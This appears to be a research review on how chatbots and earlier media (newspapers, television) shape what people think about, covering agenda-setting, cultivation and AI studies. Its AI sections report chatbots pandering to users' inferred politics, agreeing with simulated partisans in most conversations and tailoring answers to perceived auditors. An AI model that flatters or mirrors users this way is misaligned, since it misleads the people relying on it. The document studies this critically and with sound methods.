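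The researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word article about library renovations. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived. The name of the city always did, but quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few steps. In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially spanned 4.8 points. By the end, texts from both extremes had moved toward a moderate 4.4, and the scores spanned 0.6 points.

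The most relevant test used a text about how organizations should handle personal data. The text presented three perspectives, each with trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 perspectives remained, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. The texts had started to describe "pillars" or "dimensions" of the issue instead of views that people hold. Advocacy stayed low, though it rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5.

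In Bourdieu's terms, the chains removed signs of heterodoxy. The original text showed that people disagree about personal data. Someone who reads only the final text learns how the subject is organized but may not realize that anyone disputes it. This could lead readers to take a contested matter for granted without pushing them towards either side.

Most text goes through far fewer than a hundred steps, but much of the loss happened in the first 20. The instruction to share the important parts also encouraged each copy to cut, and the library article shrank to about 50 words. A person asked to do the same would drop quotations too. The experiment included only one model and no human chains, so it can't show how much of the loss is specific to AI.

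### Replies that follow the user

All of these studies sent models standard prompts. But someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour reveals a good deal about themselves, and the replies may adapt. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model play five political characters, from far left to far right, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without naming their ideology. It reports that the chatbots came to agree with the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

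The 60% to 90% range may not apply to real users, who may be less persistent than these characters. The researchers instructed the characters to try to persuade the chatbot and let them decide when it had agreed. But the chatbots also tailored their answers on subjects that nobody was arguing about. The far-left character received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. Recommendations for bars and Italian restaurants differed little between characters. Grok recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the far-left character.

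Bisbee and colleagues then looked at real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models through a free website. They listed 60 pairs of terms that American conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored the user's and the chatbot's words in each conversation from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative), leaving out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective. Across 7,674 political conversations, the chatbot's score was on average 0.32 higher for each one-point increase in the user's score. When the researchers compared conversations by the same person, the figure was 0.42.

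Part of this is surely ordinary cooperation. Someone who asks about "illegal immigrants" may get the phrase back because it identifies the topic, not because the chatbot has inferred their politics. The result fits the alignment described earlier, in which speakers settle on the same words. It also gives little sign that the chatbots' vocabulary has a shared tilt, because replies to a user with a neutral score had an estimated score close to zero.

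Tailoring could explain some of the apparent uniformity. Most audits of political bias give models a fixed questionnaire and find that they lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the models are partly adapting to the kind of person who would run such a test. If most auditors come across as the same kind of person, they will get similar answers. *IssueBench* is probably less vulnerable to this because its prompts come from ordinary users, but those prompts also lack any history.

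Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, which found that models can be sensitive to steering. Cen, one of the researchers, suggested starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there. That would limit tailoring but give more people the same opening reply.

### Opinions differ, but do the assumptions?

A chatbot can tailor its replies to each user's opinions while repeating the same background assumptions to everyone. It can adapt to whatever users reveal, and they reveal their opinions far more readily than their assumptions. Suppose a conservative and a socialist each ask how to pay for a father's care. One reply might praise private insurance and the other public funding, but both replies would rest on the assumption that the family is going to buy care. Each user would feel understood, and the shared assumption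 could spread even as their stated opinions stayed the same or moved apart.

Silent drift would require this pattern, but the audits do not establish it. *IssueBench* measured stances without varying the user, and Bisbee and colleagues varied the user but did not record what the replies presupposed. The restaurant results give reason to doubt the pattern, since they show that tailoring sometimes affects defaults as well as opinions. Users also reveal some of their assumptions, as the daughter would have if she had asked how to prepare her spare room.

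Researchers could settle the question by combining the two designs. Characters with different politics would ask for the same practical advice, and coders would separately record the opinions and presuppositions in the replies. If the presuppositions varied with the characters' politics as much as the opinions did, chatbots would be more likely to divide people than to move a whole society.

### Whether small effects last

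Even if chatbots shift everyone's assumptions in the same direction, the total effect depends on how much of each shift lasts between conversations. Suppose a week of using a chatbot shifts an assumption by 0.02 SD, far too little for most experiments to detect. If none of the shift faded, it would add up to about 1 SD over a year, a very large change. If people kept 90% of the accumulated shift from each week to the next, the total would level off at 0.02 divided by 0.1, or 0.2 SD. If they kept only half, it would level off at 0.04 SD.

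How quickly an effect fades can therefore matter more than its initial size. This arithmetic also assumes each week adds the same amount. People may stop responding to a message they have heard many times, which would shrink the weekly shift.

### When a model learns from the people it influences

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an effect could grow instead of fading. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and later models learn from those people. The possible outcome is lock-in, a state in which one belief becomes dominant and the alternatives disappear.

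Their mathematical model has *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 people, who try to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of families who pay for care. At each step, every person makes a new, imprecise observation, perhaps by hearing about another family. The AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result. Each person then combines the announcement with their own observations.

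Two trust weights determine how much the AI system and the people influence each other. λ1 is the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ2 is the weight each person gives to the AI system's announcement. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring the other's belief. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence claimed for it.

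The problem is double counting. The daughter's belief is already part of the announcement, but she treats the announcement as independent evidence and becomes more confident. The AI system then counts her belief again.

Suppose an announcement carries an amount of confidence *C*. Each person absorbs λ2*C* of it, and the AI system takes back λ1λ2*C* from each. With *N* − 1 people, the amount that returns is (*N* − 1)λ1λ2*C*. The outcome therefore depends on whether

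(*N* − 1)λ1λ2 > 1.

If the product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows each time it goes round the loop, while new observations add only a constant amount at each step. The recycled beliefs eventually outweigh the observations, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, the observations eventually outweigh the recycled beliefs, and everyone approaches the true number.

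With *N* = 101 there are 100 people, so the condition is 100λ1λ2 > 1. If the two weights are equal, each has to exceed 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the recycled confidence quadruples on each trip. If both are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and it shrinks to a quarter of its size on each trip.

This can happen even if the AI system has no bias of its own. The loop amplifies chance errors in the early observations, so the group's estimate could end up too high or too low. In all 15 simulations the researchers ran with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

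### Does a larger audience make lock-in more likely?

With a million people, the same formula requires equal weights of just over 0.001, so lock-in would look almost inevitable for a popular chatbot if the weights stayed the same as *N* grew. But Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger. They note that a poll of five million strangers may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

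The weight the AI system gives each person should shrink too. Suppose training gives all users a fixed total weight *T*, so that λ1 = *T*/(*N* − 1). Then *N* cancels out, and the condition becomes *T*λ2 > 1. If *T* is 2 and λ2 is 0.3, the product is 0.6, so the group finds the truth whether it has a hundred members or a hundred million. Researchers can therefore infer little about lock-in from the size of a chatbot's audience unless they also know how the weights change with that size.

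The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and that the AI system learns only from them. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data could prevent lock-in. The model suits prevalence estimates, which have a true value, better than ideas about what is normal or proper, which may not have one.

The researchers also ran a text-based simulation. A language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, on four topics from an online debating forum. On each topic, their views converged near one extreme. But the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

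### Looking for the loop in real conversations

To look for lock-in among real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The main measure used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

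If the loop exists, diversity should fall faster after OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data. The researchers tested this with a regression kink design, which checks whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly at a known date. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually, so they should not change the slope abruptly on the day of an update.

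On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates in the data, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5. But for the later GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one pointed upwards.

The trends over the whole year are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A loop that narrows people's ideas should have narrowed them among users of both models, but the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues consider whether people had moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

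A change in who was using the site could also affect the trend, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The main measure just missed the usual threshold. If updates had no effect, a result at least that strong would occur about 7% of the time.

Even a clear fall in the range of subjects people raise with a chatbot would not identify the cause. If a new version is better at certain tasks, people may use it more for those and so write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. The measure comes closest to salience because it records what people bring up, but that depends heavily on what they think the chatbot is good for.

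The two WildChat studies also disagree about the users. Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection, whereas Bisbee and colleagues stress that these people sought out a free, unrestricted website and often wanted to test the technology. The second description is more convincing, so WildChat is a poor guide to the general public. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are unsure why the falls occurred. They propose a browser extension that would alter chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users, which would rule out many alternative explanations.

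## How did researchers show that news sets the public agenda?

Agenda-setting is the influence of media on which issues people consider important. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. If he was right, a medium can change which issues people consider important without changing their stated opinions much.

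### A hundred undecided voters

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues they thought most important. They also systematically counted the coverage of each issue in the newspapers, news magazines and television news that reached these voters, a method called content analysis. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported a correlation of 0.97 between the prominence of issues in the news and the emphasis voters gave them.

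Researchers often compare two agendas with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the issues in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* issues without ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1),

where *d* is the difference between an issue's ranks on the two lists. Suppose two lists of seven issues differ only because two neighbours have swapped places. Each of the two has a *d* of 1, so the sum of squares is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96.

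Such figures are easy to overrate. Researchers pool the voters' answers into a single list, so they are comparing only a handful of issues, however many people answered. With seven issues, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual test for chance. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, a textbook chapter, adds that researchers often sort news and answers into very broad categories, which inflates the correlation. A pooled list may also match nobody's own priorities. If 60 voters care only about the war and 40 only about crime, the list puts war first and crime second, even though no voter cares about both.

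Even a perfect correlation would not show which way the influence ran. Voters may have adopted the priorities of the news, but editors also try to print what their readers care about. Candidates could have influenced both voters and editors. If a candidate talks about crime every night, journalists and voters will both rank crime higher, even if no voter is influenced by a newspaper.

### Which changes first?

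Researchers can measure news coverage of an issue and public concern about it over time to see whether coverage rises first. The polling company Gallup has long asked Americans, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" Researchers can compare the answers with counts of news stories from the preceding weeks.

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) describe two studies that compared news coverage with public concern over time. G. Ray Funkhouser studied the national press from 1960 to 1970 and found that coverage and public concern largely matched in amount and timing. Michael MacKuen's more sophisticated analysis covered two decades and found that concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation closely tracked coverage. Studies that compared news and opinion at a single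 moment had produced more confusing results, perhaps because issues come and go too quickly for that method to detect the effect.

If coverage of crime doubles in March and public concern rises in April, the rise in concern cannot have caused the earlier rise in coverage. But an outside event could have caused both. Newspapers report rising prices within a day, while shoppers may take weeks to notice them, so coverage would come before concern even among shoppers who never read a newspaper. Researchers can partly address this by comparing coverage and concern with figures on the problem itself, but only if someone has measured the problem well. If coverage and concern rise together while the crime rate stays flat, crime is a poor explanation for either.

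### Editing the evening news

Iyengar and his colleagues separated the effect of news from the effect of outside events by changing the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch television news in converted offices at Yale University. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about politics, which included questions about national problems. For the next four days, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's newscast, but the researchers had usually replaced one story with a real one from an archive. On the sixth day, participants answered the questions about national problems again.

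| Inserted stories | Viewers | Total length | Rank of the problem among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak US defences, November 1980 | 13 | 18 minutes | Sixth to second |
| Weak US defences, February 1981 | 15 | 17 minutes | Sixth to fourth |
| Pollution, February 1981 | 14 | 15 minutes | Fifth to second |
| Inflation, February 1981 | 15 | 21 minutes | No detectable effect on importance |

In the first experiment, the comparison group of 15 people saw no stories about defence and ranked it about the same at the end as at the start. In the second experiment, each group served as a comparison for the others. Viewers' ratings of inflation probably failed to rise because they were already near the maximum, averaging 18.5 on a scale from 4 to 20 before viewers saw any of the stories. Inflation is also what researchers call an obtrusive issue, one that people experience in their own lives and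 can judge without the news.

The groups were very small, and the way the researchers assigned viewers weakens the evidence further. They assigned whole sessions of five to ten people, rather than individuals, to a version of the news. Viewers sometimes chatted with their neighbours, so one talkative person could have affected a whole session. Iyengar and colleagues nevertheless analyzed the answers as if each viewer were independent. Their results are convincing mainly because three of the four comparisons agreed and they report strong support from two further experiments.

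They also tested whether news makes a problem seem more important by teaching people about it. Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not show a larger increase in how important they considered the problem. Those who had argued with the stories in their heads showed a smaller increase, with a correlation of −0.40, and people who knew more about politics argued more. This fits the idea of epistemic vigilance. However, the researchers did not randomly assign viewers to argue, so those who argued may have changed less because they already had firm views.

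News may influence which issues people consider important even if they don't read the stories. According to a later theory called agenda cueing, some people notice how often a subject appears, assume that journalists consider it important and adopt that judgment. Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, tested this with screenshots of a Google News page. Participants saw 24 headlines, six of them about either abortion or drug abuse and none about the other, and could not open the articles. When asked to name the most important problems facing the country, they favored the issue in the headlines, especially if the page was labeled "top stories" rather than crediting other users. A second test included both issues and varied only their position on the page. Position had no significant overall effect, so a weak cue may not be enough.

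### Tossing a coin for a whole country

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, randomized news outside the laboratory to test whether it changes what a country talks about, which experiments in an office cannot show. They spent years persuading 48 mostly small outlets, many of them progressive, to take part in some stage of the project. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, and prepared articles. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on that policy area, and tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish.

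The researchers therefore used the whole country for a week as the unit of the experiment. This avoided the risk that individuals assigned to read an article might discuss it with people in the comparison group. But a national experiment that could reach millions of people yields only one comparison. The researchers ran 35 of them between October 2014 and March 2016, across 11 policy areas.

On average, the coin toss led to about three additional articles. Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. King and colleagues estimate that Americans wrote 13,166 additional posts over the week. They describe this as a 62.7% increase, but that figure compares the week's additional posts with an average day's volume. Relative to the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans,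 for men and women, and across regions.

Only about 570 of the additional posts were about the specific subject of the articles. Most were about the wider policy area. For example, an article about one immigration protest might lead people to post about immigration in general. The articles drew roughly 27,000 additional page views, which is probably an underestimate, so many of the posts may have come from people responding to other posts.

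These estimates are imprecise. To save money, the researchers added experiments only until the main results became statistically significant. They explain that a rough confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would therefore run from about zero to twice the estimate. Posting about an issue is also different from considering it important. Someone may post about immigration because everyone else is doing so and still name the cost of living as the country's main problem. In Axios' *How news can drive our conversations* (2017), the economist Ethan Kaplan, who was not involved in the study, suggests that politicians might read the result as a short-lived effect they can ignore.

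Larger outlets may have larger effects. The researchers found that posts about water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after the *New York Times* published a story on fracking and drinking water, at a time when few people were discussing water. However, they had not randomized the timing of that story, so whatever led the newspaper to publish it then may also have contributed to the rise.

### Did opinions move as well?

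Agenda-setting is a less clear precedent than it seems for a medium changing what people think about without changing their opinions. The studies support this effect less firmly than Cohen's remark suggests.

In the newscast experiments, the importance score combined four answers: how important people considered each problem, how much they cared about it, how often they talked about it, and whether they thought the federal government should do more about it, even if that meant higher taxes. The researchers combined the answers because they were closely correlated, which suggests that people who consider a problem important also tend to want action on it. But the answer about government action is a stated opinion about policy, so the combined score cannot show whether the news raised importance without also changing that opinion.

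King and colleagues measured opinion separately. Among posts that took a side, the share agreeing with the articles rose by about 2.3 percentage points by the end of the week. The project was not designed to measure this precisely, and the result was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled five or six days of data. They stress that no one necessarily changed their mind. The articles may have prompted people who already agreed to speak up. In that case, national opinion would have stayed the same while the opinions people saw online shifted, which could affect perceived norms.

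Attention can also change a judgment without changing the beliefs behind it, an effect Iyengar and colleagues call priming. They asked viewers to rate President Carter's handling of defence and his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. Defence apparently counted for more in the overall rating when the news had dwelt on it. The corresponding correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation, but the groups were so small that chance could explain either of these gaps.

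If priming is real, a shift in salience may show up in polls about a politician even when it doesn't show up in polls about the issue. Suppose a voter thinks a president has handled pensions badly and schools well. Her answers on both subjects could stay the same for years while her overall approval falls, because pensions now come to mind first.

None of these studies tested whether opinions stayed the same using samples large enough to detect a small change. They show that attention can shift quickly, but not how often it shifts without a change in opinions.

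They also mostly concern issues that gain attention, whereas an issue that drops out of discussion is closer to doxa. The second newscast experiment offers a little evidence on this. Each group saw no stories about the other two problems, yet among viewers who saw nothing about defence or pollution, neither problem fell in the ranking. Four days without coverage is too short a time to make people forget an issue. A chatbot that never raised a subject would presumably need much longer to have that effect, and the user would need to hear little about the subject elsewhere.

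### What "most important problem" leaves out

Gallup's question covers both whether an issue is important and whether it is a problem. Most people consider clean drinking water important, but few would call it a problem where it comes out of the tap every day. If the supply became contaminated, many more would name it, although water would be no more important to them than before. *Agenda Setting Effects and Attitude Strength* (Kiousis and McCombs, 2004) cites the political scientist Diana Mutz's related point that the question has emotional overtones. Someone who names crime may be expressing worry as well as ranking priorities.

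Things a society takes for granted, such as clean water, usually matter to people without seeming like problems, so few people will name them when asked for the most important problem. Their absence from the answers therefore doesn't show whether people take them for granted or don't care about them. Because the question asks for a single problem, an issue can also fall just because another has risen. Asking people to rate each issue's importance separately avoids this, but the ratings can bunch at the top of the scale, as they did for inflation.

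Researchers later extended agenda-setting from issues to their attributes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, note that this brought agenda-setting research closer to the study of framing. The news influences whether people think about pensions (the first level) and which aspects of pensions they think about (the second level), such as the cost to the state, the strain on roofers or fairness to the young. A researcher can count how often each aspect appears in the news and ask people to describe the issue in their own words.

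The second level fits silent drift better. Two people could name pensions as the main problem and oppose a higher pension age in every survey, while one comes to associate pensions with public debt and the other with the physical toll of working longer. Their answers to Gallup's question would not change. An open question about what makes pensions a problem might reveal the shift, if the coders used categories fine enough to distinguish the two views.

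### Voice assistants, search engines and chatbots

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had begun asking whether software sets agendas. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, a study of Google results during the 2020 US election, found that the topics in search results broadly matched those in the news, although Google weighted some of them differently. Adding a topic to the query sometimes changed the mix of topics in the results.

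In *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025, first published online in 2023), Resendez, Araujo and colleagues surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days. They compared the issues considered most important by people who used different news channels, including voice assistants such as Google Assistant. The evidence did not support their hypotheses about how assistants transfer salience to users, but people who got news through assistants were less likely to agree on the country's most important issues than people who used social media or news websites.

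The researchers suggest that assistants may offer less shared context. But this was a survey of people who chose their own channels, so those who ask a speaker for the news may have had unusual interests to begin with, or may follow the news less closely. Attention to the news and trust in the channel both predicted agreement. The study is also a poor guide to current chatbots, which hold long conversations on almost any subject.

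Stefan Geiß (2026), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots with search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. For conventional queries, all three gave very similar prominence to issues and candidates. The main difference was that chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the larger ones. When a query included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to a different set of issues and parties.

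The same chatbot could therefore repeat the news agenda to one voter and give another a personal agenda. Repeating the news agenda would add little to what news already does, while personal agendas might change individuals' priorities without changing those of the country as a whole. Geiß also surveyed a small sample of voters and concluded that chatbots had little influence on the campaign, because few people used them for this and most of those who did asked conventional questions.

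Use of chatbots for news has been limited elsewhere too. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults and found that 2% often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes did, and 75% never did. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026) still described the share of the public using chatbots for news as small but growing. But these figures probably understate chatbots' opportunity to set agendas. A woman who asks a chatbot about her father's falls would not say she was getting news, even if the reply made the cost of care seem a more pressing issue.

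Content analysis is easier with chatbots than with newspapers in one respect, because researchers can ask the same question thousands of times. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, repeating each version 50 times per model. They used another model to extract key terms from the 92,800 answers and sorted the terms into 48 topics. For eight families of models, they compared versions from before and after post-training, the further training that makes replies more helpful. If a topic appeared in 20 of 50 answers before post-training and 5 of 50 afterwards, the training would have made it less salient.

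The study by Peter and colleagues is close to a second-level analysis because it records which solutions models mention once someone has raised an issue. Many audits of political bias miss this because they look for the side a model takes. But Peter and colleagues asked for single-sentence answers, which leave room for few solutions. They also studied models' answers without studying readers, whereas McCombs and Shaw studied both news coverage and voters.

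No published experiment seems to have randomly varied which issues a chatbot raised and then asked users which issues mattered most. The nearest, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), concerns personal values. Its researchers randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss someone's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written response to it. Both groups then wrote advice. The conversations temporarily shifted the priorities people reported towards a personal focus. Because the comparison group also read AI text, the experiment isolates the effect of conversing. It would have missed any effect of the text itself that shifted both groups' priorities in the same direction.

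### When the user chooses the subject

The Chapel Hill design is almost useless for studying chatbots because the user usually decides what a conversation is about, whereas an editor decides what goes on the front page. People who worry about pensions will ask about pensions, so their priorities would closely match their transcripts even if the chatbot had no influence. Measurements over time have the same weakness if people ask about a topic because they are growing more worried about it.

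Researchers can still study what the chatbot adds. The daughter brought up her father's falls, and the chatbot's reply added caregiver burnout and the cost of care. Coders could leave out the subjects a user raises and count only those the chatbot introduces as its agenda. Most of these additions will be aspects of a subject the user chose, so second-level agenda-setting is the better model. Researchers cannot use standard prompts for this if, as in Norway, a few personal details change the answer. They would need real conversations that users had agreed to share, or prompts with the kinds of detail users give.

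The newscast experiments are the easiest to adapt to conversational AI. Software can include a consideration in its replies to some users and leave it out for others, much as the Yale researchers inserted a story about defence. It can do this separately for each person, which avoids the problem they had with shared sessions. Afterwards, a researcher could ask what matters most when a parent grows frail, much as Bryanov asked about the most important problems in technology as well as in the country. A conversation about one family is more likely to affect that answer than to change how someone ranks national problems. The researcher would also need to ask for opinions on care policy, to check whether those had changed.

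Agenda cueing transfers less well to chatbots. Someone scrolling through headlines can see that a subject keeps appearing and infer that editors consider it important. A chatbot's user sees only her own conversation, and if pensions keep coming up, she knows that she raised them. She might take a cue from something the chatbot mentions unprompted, especially if she assumes it tells everyone the same thing. But neither she nor her neighbours can see whether it does, so a consideration could become prominent in thousands of private conversations before anyone noticed that others were thinking about it too.

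Repeating King and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot would require the cooperation of the company that runs it, which could vary the emphasis of replies from week to week. Public posts would be a poor measure of the effect. People share news articles because others can read them, and an article about immigration gives strangers something to argue over. Few people would post about a chatbot's advice on their father's care, so researchers would have to ask users directly or look for changes in what they say to family and friends.

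## How did researchers test whether television changes the viewer's picture of the world?

The newscast experiments at Yale lasted less than a week. If a medium changes what people take for granted, it probably needs years, and few people would let a researcher choose their television for that long. George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, studied long exposure without controlling what people watched. He hypothesized that a medium's recurring content gradually moves people's picture of the world towards that content, a process he called cultivation. For example, someone who has watched a thousand police dramas may come to assume that violence is common, without hearing an argument that cities are dangerous or being asked to rank crime among the country's problems.

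Most earlier researchers looked for the effects of single messages or genres. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* explains that cultivation researchers treat television as a whole. This approach was reasonable when Gerbner developed the idea, because three networks drew more than 90% of the American audience every night.

### Counting violence, then questioning viewers

Gerbner's team first analyzed the programmes themselves, taking about a week of evening and weekend-morning network drama each year from 1967. By 1979 they had covered 1,674 programmes. In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) reported that 80% of these contained violence, with no significant change over the 13 years. They defined violence as physical force that hurt or killed someone or credibly threatened to. They included cartoons, comedies and accidents because they thought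 viewers could learn from any of them who tends to get hurt.

Two pairs of coders watched each programme independently. To check that they were seeing the same things, the researchers calculated a coefficient of agreement,

1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement,

where the expected disagreement is what chance alone would produce. If the pairs disagree about 10% of the characters, and chance would have made them disagree about 40%, the coefficient is 0.75. The parts of the team's violence index scored between 0.65 and 0.86. Anyone who counts presuppositions in chatbot replies needs a similar check, since a presupposition is harder to spot than a punch.

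Next, the researchers compared violence on television with official crime statistics. In evening drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters and 30% of all characters took part in violence, as attackers, victims or both. In real life, there were 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people in 1970. The researchers then asked people to estimate their own chance of being involved in violence in any given week. They counted "about 1 in 10" as the television answer and "about 1 in 100" as the real-world answer.

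Finally, they sorted people by how much television they watched. They took the percentage of heavy viewers who gave the television answer, subtracted the percentage of light viewers who did, and called the result the cultivation differential. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers said 1 in 10, so the differential was zero. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers gave that answer and heavy viewers came close to 84%, so the differential was somewhat less than 22 points.

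Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, objects that neither option was accurate. The television answer should have been between 30% and 64%, and the real-world answer a third of 1%. The real-world answer was even further off than that, because the crime figure covers a year and the question was about a week. A yearly rate of 0.32 per 100 is about 1 in 16,000 per week. Even the highest crime estimate that Gerbner and colleagues cite, 3.3 per 100, gives only about 1 in 1,600. "Some kind of violence" could include unreported scuffles, but respondents who gave the real-world answer may still have been overestimating their risk.

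In its 1979 survey, the team also asked whether crime in the nation was rising, and 94% of light viewers, 95% of medium viewers and 98% of heavy viewers agreed that it was. The differential was 4 points, and it could not have exceeded 6 because so many light viewers agreed. Recorded crime was rising at the time, so the agreement did not necessarily come from television. A question on which almost everyone agrees may well concern something people take for granted, but it is poorly suited to comparing groups.

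### Estimates of the world and feelings about it

Researchers use the term first-order effects for effects on people's estimates of how common something is, such as how many people work in law enforcement or how many marriages end in divorce. Second-order effects are effects on a person's general outlook. To measure one, Gerbner's team built a "Mean World" index from three questions about whether most people can be trusted, try to be fair and try to be helpful.

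Fear of crime and estimates of its risk are largely separate. Potter describes a study in which Ogles and Sparks asked people how afraid they were of 16 crimes and then how likely they were to suffer each one. On average, almost 80% of the variation in fear was unrelated to estimated risk, a correlation of about 0.45. For most of the crimes, television was linked more strongly to fear than to estimated risk. A study that measured only estimates would have missed much of the link with fear, and a study of chatbots that measured only fear could miss a change in estimates.

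Even people's estimates may not form a single picture of the world. Hawkins and Pingree asked four of Gerbner's questions about violence and found that people who gave the answer matching television's portrayal on one question were no more likely than others to do so on another.

For second-order effects, it is also hard to say what the television answer is. Researchers can count murders, but viewers also notice how the story ends. If the police catch the killer every week, a viewer might conclude that the world is fairly safe. Critics including Horace Newcomb raised this point early on. It applies to chatbots too. A coder can count how often replies mention paid care, but a reader who sees the prices each time may conclude that ordinary families can't afford it.

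Many second-order measures are also opinion questions. For one index, the Gerbner team asked respondents whether a woman should work if her husband can support her and whether they would vote for a qualified woman for President. In most groups, heavy viewers gave more sexist answers. Cultivation researchers therefore never established that television changes background assumptions without changing stated opinions. They mostly measured the two separately or combined them in one index.

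The psychologist L. J. Shrum explained first-order effects by ease of recall. People guessing how common lawyers or murders are usually don't have a statistic in mind, so they judge by how easily they can think of examples. Heavy viewers can think of more, and they rarely consider whether an example came from a drama or from life. In support of this, Shrum and his colleagues found that heavy viewers answered such questions faster.

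In a 1998 experiment, Shrum, Robert Wyer and Thomas O'Guinn reminded some people of television before asking for their estimates. Heavier viewers gave higher estimates than lighter viewers only in the group that received no reminder. People in the other group had presumably discounted the examples they recognized as coming from television. An assumption that disappears after a single reminder falls far short of Bourdieu's doxa, although nobody gives viewers that reminder in everyday life.

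### Did television cause the difference?

In American surveys of the 1970s, heavy viewers tended to have lower incomes and less education than light viewers, and people with less education are more mistrustful whatever they watch. Gerbner's team therefore compared heavy and light viewers of similar income, then of similar education, and so on for other characteristics, usually one at a time.

Controlling for one thing at a time can leave a false result in place. Suppose that, however much television they watch, 70% of poor people with little schooling are mistrustful and 50% of poor people with more schooling are. If 80% of the poor heavy viewers have little schooling, and 40% of the poor light viewers do, then 66% of the heavy viewers and 58% of the light viewers are mistrustful. A researcher who controls only for income will find an 8-point gap that television did not cause. The gap disappears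 only when the researcher controls for income and schooling together.

In 1980, the sociologist Paul Hirsch published a reanalysis of the national survey data that Gerbner's team had used. When he applied several controls at once, the relationship between viewing and people's outlook almost disappeared. Michael Hughes reached a similar conclusion from the same surveys. Hirsch also separated people who watched no television from light viewers. The non-viewers were the most fearful and alienated group, though they should have been the least fearful if television makes people fearful.

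Potter found that the results also depended on how researchers grouped viewers. Gerbner's team had used different boundaries in different analyses, and in one article "light viewer" could mean someone who watched up to two hours a day or someone who rarely watched crime shows. When Potter divided his own data in four ways, he could get almost any pattern by moving the boundaries.

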